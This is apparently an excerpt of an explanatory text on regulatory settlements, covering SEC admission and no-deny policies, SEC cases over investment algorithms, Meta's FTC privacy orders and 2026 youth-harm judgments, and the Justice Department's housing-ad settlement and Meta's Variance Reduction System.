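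NIU College of Law's *Prof. Rosenfeld's Work Cited in Wall Street Journal Article* records that the SEC later announced it would revive the policy. The announcement came in 2021, under Gary Gensler. That December, JPMorgan's securities arm paid $125 million and admitted that its staff had discussed business on private phones and messaging apps without keeping records. Like Citigroup's faulty reports, this misconduct gave customers little reason to sue.

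### Why the experiment cannot measure deterrence

An admission deters companies only if they think they are likely to have to make one. The invented pricing company from the start of this subject faced a cost when caught of $180 million without an admission and $340 million with one. If 5% of settlements include admissions, its average cost when caught is $188 million. With a 25% chance of detection, its expected cost rises from $45 million to $47 million, which is too small an increase to change any company's plans when the gain is $200 million. A very large bank could reasonably have expected a higher chance of having to make an admission, but the facts it admitted might still have cost it little.

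Private suits were supposed to make admissions expensive for defendants, but Winship and Robbennolt found only eight settlements, out of 96, in which a defendant that made an admission also faced a securities class action over the same conduct. They did not measure whether the admissions affected the outcomes of those suits.

There is also no usable comparison group. The SEC chose which defendants had to admit something, so a difference in their later behaviour might reflect the kind of firm it chose rather than the effect of the admission. Rosenfeld found that the SEC treated similar cases differently, which could have made comparison easier, because haphazard choices are closer to a random experiment than careful ones. But only 59 organisations made admissions between 2014 and 2017, and neither study tracked their later conduct. Repeat violations are uncommon enough over a few years that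 a sample this small would reveal only a very large effect.

The experiment tested critics' prediction that requiring admissions would stall enforcement. The SEC brought 734 cases in fiscal 2012, 676 in 2013, 755 in 2014 and 868 in 2016, so enforcement did not collapse. However, the SEC's way of counting cases has its critics, and the City of Miami chose a trial in 2016 mainly because it would not make admissions. The SEC also asked for admissions in only one case out of 20 or 30, which gives little evidence of what would happen if it asked in all of them.

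### The end of the no-deny clause

On May 18, 2026, the SEC abolished a 1972 rule that required companies settling with it to promise not to deny the allegations in public. The agency also committed not to enforce this promise in the thousands of earlier settlements that contain it.

The SEC may still settle with companies that admit nothing, and may still negotiate for admissions when it wants them. In practice, its settlements now work much like those of most other federal agencies, in that a company can pay and then say it did nothing wrong.

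The change came while the rule was being challenged in court. Opponents called the clause a gag that violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. Thomas Powell, the lead challenger in *Powell v. SEC*, had settled after the SEC accused him in 2021 of misleading investors in more than a dozen oil and gas offerings. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the rule because people can voluntarily give up constitutional rights in a settlement. The court accepted that the SEC had a proper interest in being able to prove its allegations in court if a defendant later denied them, but not in protecting its reputation. It left room for challenges to particular agreements.

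Other judges were more hostile. In an earlier case, Judge Edith Jones of the appeals court for Texas and its neighbours wrote of the clause that "a more effective prior restraint is hard to imagine", using the legal term for a ban on speech before it occurs. Powell and his fellow challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear their case in March 2026. The SEC (2026) opposed the request after abolishing the rule. The justices turned it down without comment on June 29, the ABA Journal reported, leaving the constitutional question open. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, the group behind the challenge, reported in its press release *Eight Years of NCLA Litigation Brings End to SEC and CFTC's Gag* (2026) that the agency regulating futures and swaps had also dropped its version of the rule.

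#### Does a denial weaken a settlement?

In January 2024, Gensler and a majority of the commissioners rejected a petition against the rule that bars settling defendants from denying the SEC's allegations. He argued that without the rule, defendants would "dismiss sanctions as the cost of doing business" and the SEC, having settled, could no longer prove them wrong. He also thought that a denial would muddle the message to the public. A manager at another firm who reads both the SEC's order and the company's denial may conclude that the offence was a technicality.

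The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The agency expected denials to do minimal harm, and noted that the Justice Department and most other agencies settle without a no-deny clause. It knew of no case it had ever tried to reopen because of a denial. It also argued that social media had made it hard to tell public statements from private ones, and that dropping the clause would allow settlements with people who refused to sign it, which might get money to victims sooner.

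The lack of enforcement is limited evidence, because defendants may have kept quiet as they had promised, leaving the SEC with nothing to reopen. The challengers' main complaint was that the clause did keep people quiet. The comparison with other agencies is also of limited help, because the SEC cited no evidence that those agencies' settlements deter as well as its own.

Even so, the loss to deterrence is probably small. The clause never stopped a company from contesting the facts against its victims in court, so victims are no worse off there. If the psychology experiments on accusations are a guide, a denial changes few minds. A company that can deny freely may also settle sooner and accept a larger payment. Gibson Dunn's *Undeniably Deniable* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, raises the possibility that SEC staff will respond by asking for more admissions or writing harsher orders,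 although the agency has said that its practice on admissions will not change. Free denial probably does the most damage in cases about software, where outsiders cannot check who is right by inspecting the code.

### Three settlements over investment algorithms

All three of the following settlements date from before the repeal, and none contains an admission. They concern software that invests other people's money.

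AXA Rosenberg managed about $70 billion with a quantitative model, software that picks investments from data. A coding error had disabled a component that managed risk. According to PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges Quant Manager With Fraud*, the founder, Barr Rosenberg, learned of the error in June 2009, told others to keep quiet and not to fix it immediately, and in October denied to the board that the model had any significant errors. The firm corrected the code after about five months. It told the SEC's examiners about the error in March 2010, after hearing that they were coming, and told its clients in April.

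In February 2011 the firm agreed to pay $217 million, which a consulting firm had calculated as its clients' total losses, and a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg later paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither he nor the firm admitted wrongdoing. But the firm said publicly that it deeply regretted the coding error's effect on its clients, so by then there was little dispute that the error had happened.

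Charles Schwab's automated adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, chose investments for customers without charging an advisory fee. Instead, Schwab earned money on the cash it required customers to hold, which was between 6% and 29.4% of their money according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). From 2015 to 2018, Schwab's disclosures said it set the cash level by a disciplined method that sought the best returns, but its own analyses showed that the cash would leave customers worse off under most market conditions. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) announced a $187 million settlement for those customers, made up of $52 million in disgorgement and interest and a $135 million penalty.

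Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, settled in January 2025. The SEC alleged that the firm's staff had recognised by March 2019 that employees could alter its trading models without proper controls, and that the firm did not deal with the weakness until August 2023. In the meantime an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties and had already repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost money. The SEC also accused it of making departing employees declare that they had not complained to any government agency. This matters for detection because insiders are often the only people who can see that a model has gone wrong.

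In each case the SEC published a detailed account that the firm neither admitted nor denied. Even without an admission, AXA Rosenberg's clients obtained a further $65 million through a private suit led by four pension funds (Insurance Journal, *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million*, 2011). But a federal judge dismissed a class action over the Schwab product in the SEC's case on June 7, six days before the SEC settlement (ThinkAdvisor, 2022), so an admission would have come too late to influence that ruling.

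The calculation is clearest for Schwab. If the $52 million roughly equals what the firm gained, paying $187 million makes the practice unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds about 28%, compared with 63% on Citigroup's terms. AXA Rosenberg's penalty was only about 12% of its clients' losses, and what the firm gained by hiding the error is unknown. Losing clients hurt the firm far more than the penalty did. By June 2011 it managed $29 billion, a fall of $41 billion that was partly due to withdrawals over the error. At an assumed fee of 0.3% a year, that fall would cost the firm about $123 million annually, nearly five times the penalty. Pension funds can move their money elsewhere, but rejected job applicants and people wrongly flagged by a shop's cameras have no similar leverage.

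The settlements with AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and Schwab compensated for past harm more than they ended continuing harm. The AXA Rosenberg error and the weakness at Two Sigma were gone before either firm settled, and the SEC's allegations against Schwab stop in November 2018, more than three years before the SEC's order against the firm. Schwab's terms covered what it told customers and did not require it to lower the cash holdings, which it publicly defended when it settled. The order would allow a portfolio with the same share of cash as long as Schwab described it honestly, but an honest description helps only customers who read it and understand what the cash costs them.

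AXA Rosenberg had to hire an independent consultant with expertise in quantitative investing to review its disclosures, according to a summary in NYU's database of SEC cases. The firm also accepted duties on oversight and record-keeping. Schwab's consultant had to review the firm's policies on disclosure, advertising and marketing. These consultants, particularly AXA Rosenberg's, were better placed than a lawyer working from a checklist. But the published terms set no numerical standard for either firm's software, such as a limit on the returns customers could lose by holding cash.

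All three firms accepted orders to cease and desist from further violations. These orders have no end date but, as with FTC orders, a breach carries no penalty until the agency brings a new case. They are therefore a weaker threat than the lifetime ban on AXA Rosenberg's founder, which took effect without any further finding. Rosenfeld complained that under the admissions policy, companies often admitted misconduct for which the SEC charged no individual. The founder's settlement did better on this point, even without an admission, because it penalized the person who had decided to hide the error.

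## Facebook's privacy orders and the 2026 judgments over young users

The SEC's admissions came from many companies, and nobody tracked what those companies did next. Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, has a longer record. It settled with the FTC over privacy in 2012 and again in 2019, without an admission either time. In 2026 it settled with most of the states over harm to teenagers and lost two jury trials in New Mexico.

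### The 2012 order and Cambridge Analytica

The FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. In December 2009, for example, the company made friend lists public without asking. Users could limit a post to their friends, but apps their friends had installed could still collect it. The consent order became final in August 2012 and was due to run for 20 years. It required no payment, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

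Under the order, Facebook could not misrepresent how it protected users' information. It needed a user's express consent before sharing private information beyond what the user's settings allowed, and it had to cut off access to material within 30 days of a user deleting it. It also had to run a privacy programme and hire an independent assessor to report on it every two years. Each breach could cost up to $16,000. The agreement included Facebook's express denial of the allegations, and one commissioner, Thomas Rosch, voted against the order partly for that reason. He also doubted that the order's wording clearly covered what apps did with users' information.

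He was right to worry about apps. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz as a Facebook app, and about 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about their users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people, more than 300 for each person who installed the app. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that later received its own FTC order.

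Facebook said in 2018 that none of this had broken the 2012 order, because a separate setting let users restrict what their friends' apps could collect. The FTC later alleged that the setting was hard to find. In December 2012, four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a warning about friends' apps from its main privacy page. The order tied the duty to users' settings, which Facebook designed. A plain ban on collecting friends' data through apps would have left much less room for dispute.

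The outside assessments, written by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, did not expose the problem. The report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy. Facebook had learned of the transfer to Cambridge Analytica in December 2015, during that period, but users learned the full story only from the press in March 2018. The New York Times reported later that year that the first assessment, in 2013, had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked how phone makers handled the user data they could access. The FTC took no public action on that finding. The reviewers relied heavily on what Facebook's managers told them about the company's controls, so a favorable report mostly confirmed that the controls existed as described.

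### The $5 billion settlement

The FTC opened an investigation in March 2018 and announced a settlement in July 2019. It alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about friends' apps and by failing to vet the developers. It also alleged that Facebook had used phone numbers supplied for account security to target advertising. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion civil penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

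The penalty was by far the largest any regulator had imposed over privacy. It equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and about 23% of that year's profit. Even so, the company's shares rose when the press first reported the figure. Investors may have feared something worse, or may have been glad to know the amount. The reaction fits the worry that a settlement turns an open-ended liability into a price, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

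The new duties were much more demanding than the old ones. Facebook had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, review the privacy risks of each new product before launch, and supervise app developers more closely. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and faced personal penalties for false certification. The independent reviewer now needed the FTC's approval and had to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on management, which addressed the main weakness of the earlier assessments. The order still left Facebook free to collect data and sell advertising as before, apart from specific bans such as one on using phone numbers provided for security to target advertising.

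Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the business model behind the violations unchanged and released the company's officers from claims over past breaches. The majority replied that no court would have reorganized Facebook's management after a trial. Shareholders later sued, alleging the board had overpaid to keep Zuckerberg out of the case. The directors settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial.

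Judge Timothy Kelly approved the FTC settlement in April 2020. He called the alleged conduct "stunning" and suggested he might have chosen different remedies, but he deferred to the government, much as the Second Circuit had told Judge Rakoff to do in the Citigroup case.

### The FTC's attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to rewrite the 2020 order. The stricter rules on evidence had produced a more critical report, in which the new reviewer found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. The FTC also alleged that the company had let some apps keep receiving users' data after promising to cut them off, and that coding errors in Messenger Kids, a chat app for children, had let children talk to contacts their parents had not approved.

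The proposal would have barred Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. It would also have barred Meta from releasing new products until the reviewer confirmed in writing that the privacy programme met the order's terms. The FTC argued that it could make these changes through its own proceeding, without going back to court.

Meta asked Judge Kelly to stop the proceeding, arguing that the FTC could not rewrite a settlement that both sides had agreed to and a court had approved. He refused in November 2023, ruling that his court did not control the agency's order. Two days later Meta filed a new suit claiming that the FTC's structure is unconstitutional, partly because the same commissioners act as prosecutors and judges. In March 2024 another judge declined to halt the FTC while that suit continued. Neither ruling decided whether the agency may make the changes. By then, ten months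 after the FTC had proposed them, none was in force. The attempt shows how hard it is to tighten a settlement, even for an agency that wrote the order and had a reviewer's report.

### The states' consent judgment

Teenagers got new protections from the states instead. In October 2023, a large group of states sued Meta in federal court in California, alleging that it designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by young people, misled the public about the risks and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial began on August 18, 2026. The parties settled eight days later, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment the same day.

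Meta denies the allegations and any liability. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, the documents also state that the agreement sets no standard of care and that Rule 408 keeps it out of other cases, except to approve, interpret or enforce it.

The published totals differ by almost $2 billion.

| Source of the figure | Fixed | Conditional | Maximum |
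|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement's payment schedule, 51 jurisdictions | $11.66bn | $5.02bn | $16.68bn |
| New Jersey's attorney general | $12.1bn | $5.0bn | $17.1bn |
| Meta's announcement | $12.7bn | $5.3bn | $18.0bn |
| Meta's quarterly report | $13.3bn | $5.3bn | $18.59bn |

Part of the gap is Texas, which announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta counts Texas in its own total. Its quarterly report, summarized in Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026), adds $75 million for the states' costs and about $500 million to settle privacy claims.

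According to Meta (2026), the states receive the conditional part of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok both adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pays a matching amount. Meta can't make its competitors accept these terms, which would require them to pay billions of dollars, so the fixed sum of about $12.7 billion is the better measure of the settlement. Because Meta will pay this sum in ten annual instalments, it is worth less than $12.7 billion today. The company expected to record a charge of approximately $10 billion for the whole agreement, which is about the present value of ten payments of $1.27 billion at an interest rate of 5%.

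The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the main product changes. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide like counts, silence most notifications at night and during school hours, and ban cosmetic-surgery filters. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Teenagers can choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems do not personalize.

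That feed is optional, so the personalized feed remains the default unless a teenager or parent changes it. Teenagers can also turn off autoplay, but Meta doesn't have to turn it off for them. In these respects the consent judgment approves a version of the design the states attacked, with a cap on the hours. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, made a related complaint in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), calling for more action on the data practices behind the harm.

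The states gave up known and unknown claims arising from the conduct they had alleged. Individuals and school districts kept their claims, and thousands of their suits continue. The states also kept the right to pursue some investigations listed in a letter from Colorado's attorney general. The letter is not attached to the judgment, so outsiders cannot tell which investigations Meta still faces.

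### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the settlement. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had brought two cases of his own against Meta in state court.

He filed the child-safety case in December 2023. After a trial of almost seven weeks, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. The *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court explains that jurors reached this count by deciding how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used them if it had. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million.

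Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, and ruled on August 6 that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. He ordered Meta to pay about $567 million towards prevention, screening and treatment, which brought the total to $942 million by the New Mexico Department of Justice's count. The state had asked for more, but he limited the funding to five years, excluded new clinics, and reduced the amount to reflect the part that other social media companies had played.

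The privacy case dates from 2021 and grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. On September 25, 2026, a jury found 43,899,720 wilful violations of the same statute. According to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), the violations arose from 26 statements that Facebook made between 2010 and 2021 about its data practices, misinformation, hate speech and equal enforcement of its rules. Each statement was counted once for every person it could have been expected to reach, an average of about 1.7 million people in a state of roughly 2.1 million.

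The maximum penalty, at $5,000 per violation, came to $219.5 billion. On October 21 Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, about $570 each, with interest of 15% a year until Meta pays. He postponed his decision on an injunction.

The two penalties differ so much mainly because of how the juries counted violations. The child-safety jury counted one violation per misled teenager, however many misleading statements the teenager had seen. Had the privacy jury counted each statement once, the maximum would have been $130,000. The same 26 statements can yield $130,000 or $219.5 billion depending on the counting method, which makes the penalty almost impossible to predict. That may frighten other companies more than a known penalty would, but it also gives an appeals court an obvious reason to intervene. Lawyers and academics interviewed by Reuters think Meta has a strong case for a reduction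 (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

Meta has not yet paid either judgment in full. In the child-safety case, the company asked the judge to let it post a $1.8 billion bond to stop the state from collecting, according to New Mexico News Port. On September 8, it moved to cancel the penalty and the nuisance ruling, and the court stayed the judgment. In the privacy case, Meta told investors in its October quarterly report that it would appeal and had set money aside, but it did not give the amount. If the penalty survived intact, interest at 15% would add $3.75 billion for each year of delay.

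### What each route produced

| | States' consent judgment | New Mexico, child safety | New Mexico, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit to judgment | October 2023 to August 2026 | December 2023 to August 2026 | 2021 to October 2026 |
| Liability | Meta denies it | Jury verdict and judge's findings | Jury verdict |
| Money | About $12.7bn fixed, $5.3bn conditional | $375m penalty, $567m fund | $25bn penalty |
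| Daily use | Two hours by default; a parent can lift it | At most 90 hours a month | Undecided |
| Notifications | Mostly off at night and in school hours | Mostly off at night and in school hours | Undecided |
| Ranking | Optional non-personalized feed | No order on algorithms | Undecided |
| Checking | Independent reviewer for five years | Meta reports to the court twice a year | Undecided |
| Duration | Mostly ten years; time limits start with five | Five years | Undecided |
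| Status, late October 2026 | In force | Stayed | Meta plans to appeal |

Settling did not save much time before judgment, since the states and New Mexico sued within six weeks of each other and got their judgments within three weeks of each other. The timing differed after judgment, because Meta had six months from August 27 to make the changes in the consent judgment, while New Mexico's child-safety orders are still waiting on the court. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year term pauses during an appeal, so an appeal would delay Meta's duties without shortening them.

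New Mexico's trials put far more evidence on the public record. Judge Biedscheid cited an internal Meta presentation from 2020 in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and so to less time spent. Meta's researchers reported in another presentation, from 2022, that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed behaviour associated with problematic use. An internal document from 2019 recorded that 26% of the accounts recommended to adults suspected of grooming children for sexual abuse belonged to teenagers. The consent judgment contains no findings, though some evidence came out in the first days of the California trial.

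A final verdict in New Mexico could also help other plaintiffs through issue preclusion, as in *Parklane*, but only if it survives appeal and the jury decided the same issue that their claims raise.

The settlement went further on product design than the trial did. Biedscheid agreed with the state that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms encourage problematic use, but he refused to restrict them. He thought an order would probably conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and that it would be unfair to restrict Meta but not its competitors. Meta could agree to a non-personalized feed and autoplay controls without raising either problem. The FTC's majority had defended the 2019 settlement in much the same way, and the New Mexico ruling is good evidence for their argument.

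Although he refused to regulate algorithms more broadly, he barred Meta from recommending any under-18 account to an adult not already connected to its owner. He considered such recommendations the main source of sexual exploitation on the platforms, so this ban may matter more to children's safety than the optional feed. Compliance is also easy to check, because it depends only on whether Meta recommends the account.

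The limits on use differ in a similar way. New Mexico's cap is 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and the order gives parents no power to lift it. The states' limit is lower, at two hours a day, but parents can waive it. Whether that limit changes anything will depend largely on how many parents waive it, and neither side has data on that yet.

New Mexico asked for a monitor, but Biedscheid refused because the state had not defined what the monitor would measure. He tried instead to write objective requirements that the state could enforce by returning to court. Some are strict, such as a human review within 48 hours of every report of child sexual exploitation. A weak one requires Meta to raise its detection rate for new child abuse images by at least 5% over the five years, so an increase from 60% to 63% could be enough.

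The states' settlement provides for an independent reviewer with broad access to information and the right to take concerns directly to the attorneys general. On paper, this is better than the FTC's 2012 arrangement. But the reviewer's annual checks last only five years, while most of the product terms last ten, so there may be no outside check on them in the last five. The time limit and night-time block also run for five years at first. They extend to ten years and become stricter only if competitors sign up.

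### Did the trials make the settlement larger?

The timing suggests that the court proceedings pushed Meta to settle. Meta and the states had negotiated for more than two years without success. They agreed 20 days after the New Mexico nuisance ruling and, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), the day after the head of Instagram testified. Meta also told investors that its July expense forecast had not allowed for the charge of about $10 billion. Its plans therefore probably changed between late July and late August, when the nuisance ruling came and the California trial began. But companies usually record such a charge only once a loss is probable and they can estimate it, so the forecast could have left out an offer that was already under discussion.

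The amounts in New Mexico give the theory mixed support. The March jury awarded less than a fifth of what the state had sought, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). Meta did not settle with the other states until five months later. The $25 billion penalty came two months after the settlement, so it cannot have influenced it. But the child-safety judgment came to about $450 for each resident of New Mexico, compared with about $40 per resident in the settling states. A similar result across the country would have cost Meta more than $140 billion. State laws differ too much to take that figure literally, but even a small chance of a judgment that size would be a strong reason to settle.

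Meta would have had reasons to pay a large sum even if there had been no trial in New Mexico. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) pointed out that the California trial covered only four states, and PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reported that the other states' cases were due to follow. The settlement also encourages Meta's biggest competitors to accept the same limits. Nor was it unusually large for a company of Meta's size. The fixed payments equal about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $201 billion. The 2019 FTC settlement, which Facebook reached without a trial, cost 9% of the previous year's revenue, all of it due at once.

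The number of states suing probably best explains the size of the settlement. The trials more plausibly explain why Meta settled in August rather than later. Litigation had also begun to change the products before any court ordered changes. Meta launched Teen Accounts, which give teenagers stricter default settings, in 2024, the year after the states and New Mexico sued, and Biedscheid found that the company had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during his case.

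The terms seem to reflect Meta's influence as much as the courts'. The notification rules in the New Mexico order and the states' settlement cover almost identical hours, from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days. Biedscheid wrote that he had largely adopted Meta's proposals on problematic use and had found its measures on notifications "compelling". Meta had submitted those proposals in June, two months before either judgment, so the similarity may reflect what the company was already prepared to do rather than the states copying the New Mexico order.

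## Meta's housing advertisements and a settlement with numerical targets

Judge Biedscheid refused New Mexico's request for a monitor for Meta because the state had not defined what the monitor would measure. More than three years earlier, the Justice Department had dealt with that problem in its own case against Meta, over who sees housing ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta admitted nothing in that case either, but it agreed to numerical targets for how its software distributes the ads. An outside firm checked the figures every four months, and academic researchers later ran their own tests, so there is far better evidence than in the SEC cases about whether the practice changed.

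### The 2019 settlement and Special Ad Audiences

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing and housing ads based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. The civil rights group National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018 and settled in March 2019.

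The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta carried forward the main terms. From December 2019, Facebook published all active housing ads in a searchable library and screened incoming ads to find the ones for housing. It also removed options that let housing advertisers target protected groups. The agreement requires Meta to remove an option if its name describes a protected group or appears to be associated with one. An option with a neutral name can stay, even if nearly everyone it selects is white.

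The 2019 settlement also changed Facebook's Lookalike Audience tool. An advertiser supplies a group of people, such as its current customers, and the tool finds other users who resemble them. If a landlord's tenants are mostly white, the users it finds may be mostly white too. Facebook modified the tool for housing ads and called the new version Special Ad Audience. According to Search Engine Land's *HUD settlement changes the way Meta delivers housing ads*, Special Ad Audience also replaced Lookalike Audience for job and credit ads.

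Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues audited both versions of the tool from outside the company in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022). Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the result as demographic bias that persisted despite the 2019 settlement. This happens because where people live, what they like and how they use the site can all be clues to their race, so a tool can reproduce the racial make-up of a landlord's tenant list without using race.

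This is a clear case of a settlement approving a slightly altered version of a practice. The civil rights settlement allowed the tool to return under a new name, and housing advertisers could use it for about three more years.

### The 2022 settlement

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, had opened its own case in 2018. It charged Facebook on March 28, 2019, nine days after the civil rights groups announced their settlement. The charge also covered the software that decides which users see an ad. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge. The Justice Department then had 30 days to sue, but it and Facebook agreed to suspend the deadline and negotiated for about three years. On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department filed its complaint and the settlement together. Judge John Koeltl, of the federal court in Manhattan, approved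 the settlement within a week.

The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists the three practices in the complaint. The complaint alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to target housing ads by protected characteristics, that its Lookalike and Special Ad tools considered those characteristics when searching for similar users, and that its delivery software relied on them when choosing which members of an advertiser's audience would see an ad. The department claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

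Ad delivery was the new issue and the hardest to fix. An advertiser might choose an audience of 100,000 people but have money to reach only 5,000. Meta's software picks the 5,000, largely by predicting who will respond. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests or activity could affect how ads reach different demographic groups, even where advertisers cannot target by age, gender or ZIP code. The company thus publicly accepted much of the explanation for how delivery can differ between groups, though Reuters (2022) reported that it denied wrongdoing. An admission here would have added little to what outsiders knew about the software, but it could still have helped people suing Meta over it.

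Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. Meta took in that much revenue about every 18 seconds in 2025. Users who had missed housing ads received nothing, and it would have been very hard to identify them.

Meta was under pressure to agree on numerical targets because the settlement would become void without them, and the Justice Department could then take the case to trial. The two sides had until the end of 2022 to agree, a deadline later extended by nine days. To be released from the department's claims, Meta also had to produce a new delivery system that the government accepted and put it into use.

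Meta also had to stop delivering housing ads through Special Ad Audiences. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reported that the company had withdrawn the tool. Meta had to submit any new targeting option for housing ads to the government, which had 30 days to object, and a judge would decide disputes. Withdrawing a tool is easy to verify and leaves little room for a renamed replacement. Correcting the delivery software was harder because Meta would keep using it.

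### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's new software, the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who could have seen a housing ad with those who did, then adjusts who sees the ad next to narrow the gap.

The calculation starts with the eligible audience, which is all users who fit the advertiser's choices and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each user is weighted by the number of ads they saw. If women in the audience saw 50,000 ads in that period and men also saw 50,000, each group has an eligible ratio of 50%, regardless of how many women and men there are.

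Once the ad is running, Meta calculates a delivery ratio for each group. This is the group's share of the ad's impressions, where an impression is one showing of the ad to one user. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose that men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women. The two differences of 0.1 add up to 0.2, and half of that is 0.1, or 10%. Meta would therefore have to move 10% of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. Mathematicians call this measure the Earth Mover's Distance.

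For race, the sum covers white, Hispanic and African American users and a fourth group for everyone else. With more groups, the variance can be small even when one group has a large shortfall. Suppose an ad's eligible ratios are 60% white, 15% Hispanic, 15% African American and 10% other, and its delivery ratios are 68%, 14%, 9% and 9%. The variance is 8%, but African American users received 40% less than their share.

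To close the gap, the system changes the ad's chances in Meta's auctions. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete on their total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the likelihood that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Meta's software sets all three numbers for most advertisers, who name a budget and let Meta bid for them. The Variance Reduction System adjusts the bid with a multiplier. If a housing ad has a bid of $1, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.01, its total value is 0.03 (1 × 0.02 + 0.01), and it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.032. Raising the bid by 20% increases the housing ad's total value to 0.034, and it wins. The system can also lower the bid for users in a group that has already received more than its share of impressions.

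A machine-learning module uses the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user to decide whether to raise or lower each bid. It does not receive the user's sex or race, but it could hardly work if the summary contained no clues to either.

To measure the variance, Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It keeps no record of race, so it infers race from surname and ZIP code using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method gives a probability for each racial group, and Meta assigns the user to the most likely group if its probability is at least 50%. Meta then adds random noise to the totals to keep anyone from working out an individual's estimated race. Imana and colleagues warn that ignoring errors in the inference may make disparities look smaller than they are.

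The system also takes the advertiser's choices as given. If an advertiser picks an area where few Black people live, the eligible audience includes few Black people, and an ad shown in the same proportions has a variance of zero. The system corrects the bias that Meta's delivery software adds, which leaves bias from the advertiser's choices to the limits on targeting options.

### The targets and the reviewer

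The targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance falls within a given limit. They rose in three stages during 2023, as the Department of Justice (2023) explained in a letter to the court on behalf of both sides. According to the letter, ads with more than 1,000 impressions made up the vast majority of housing ads. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives Meta's results for May to August 2024.

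| Ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Target by April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

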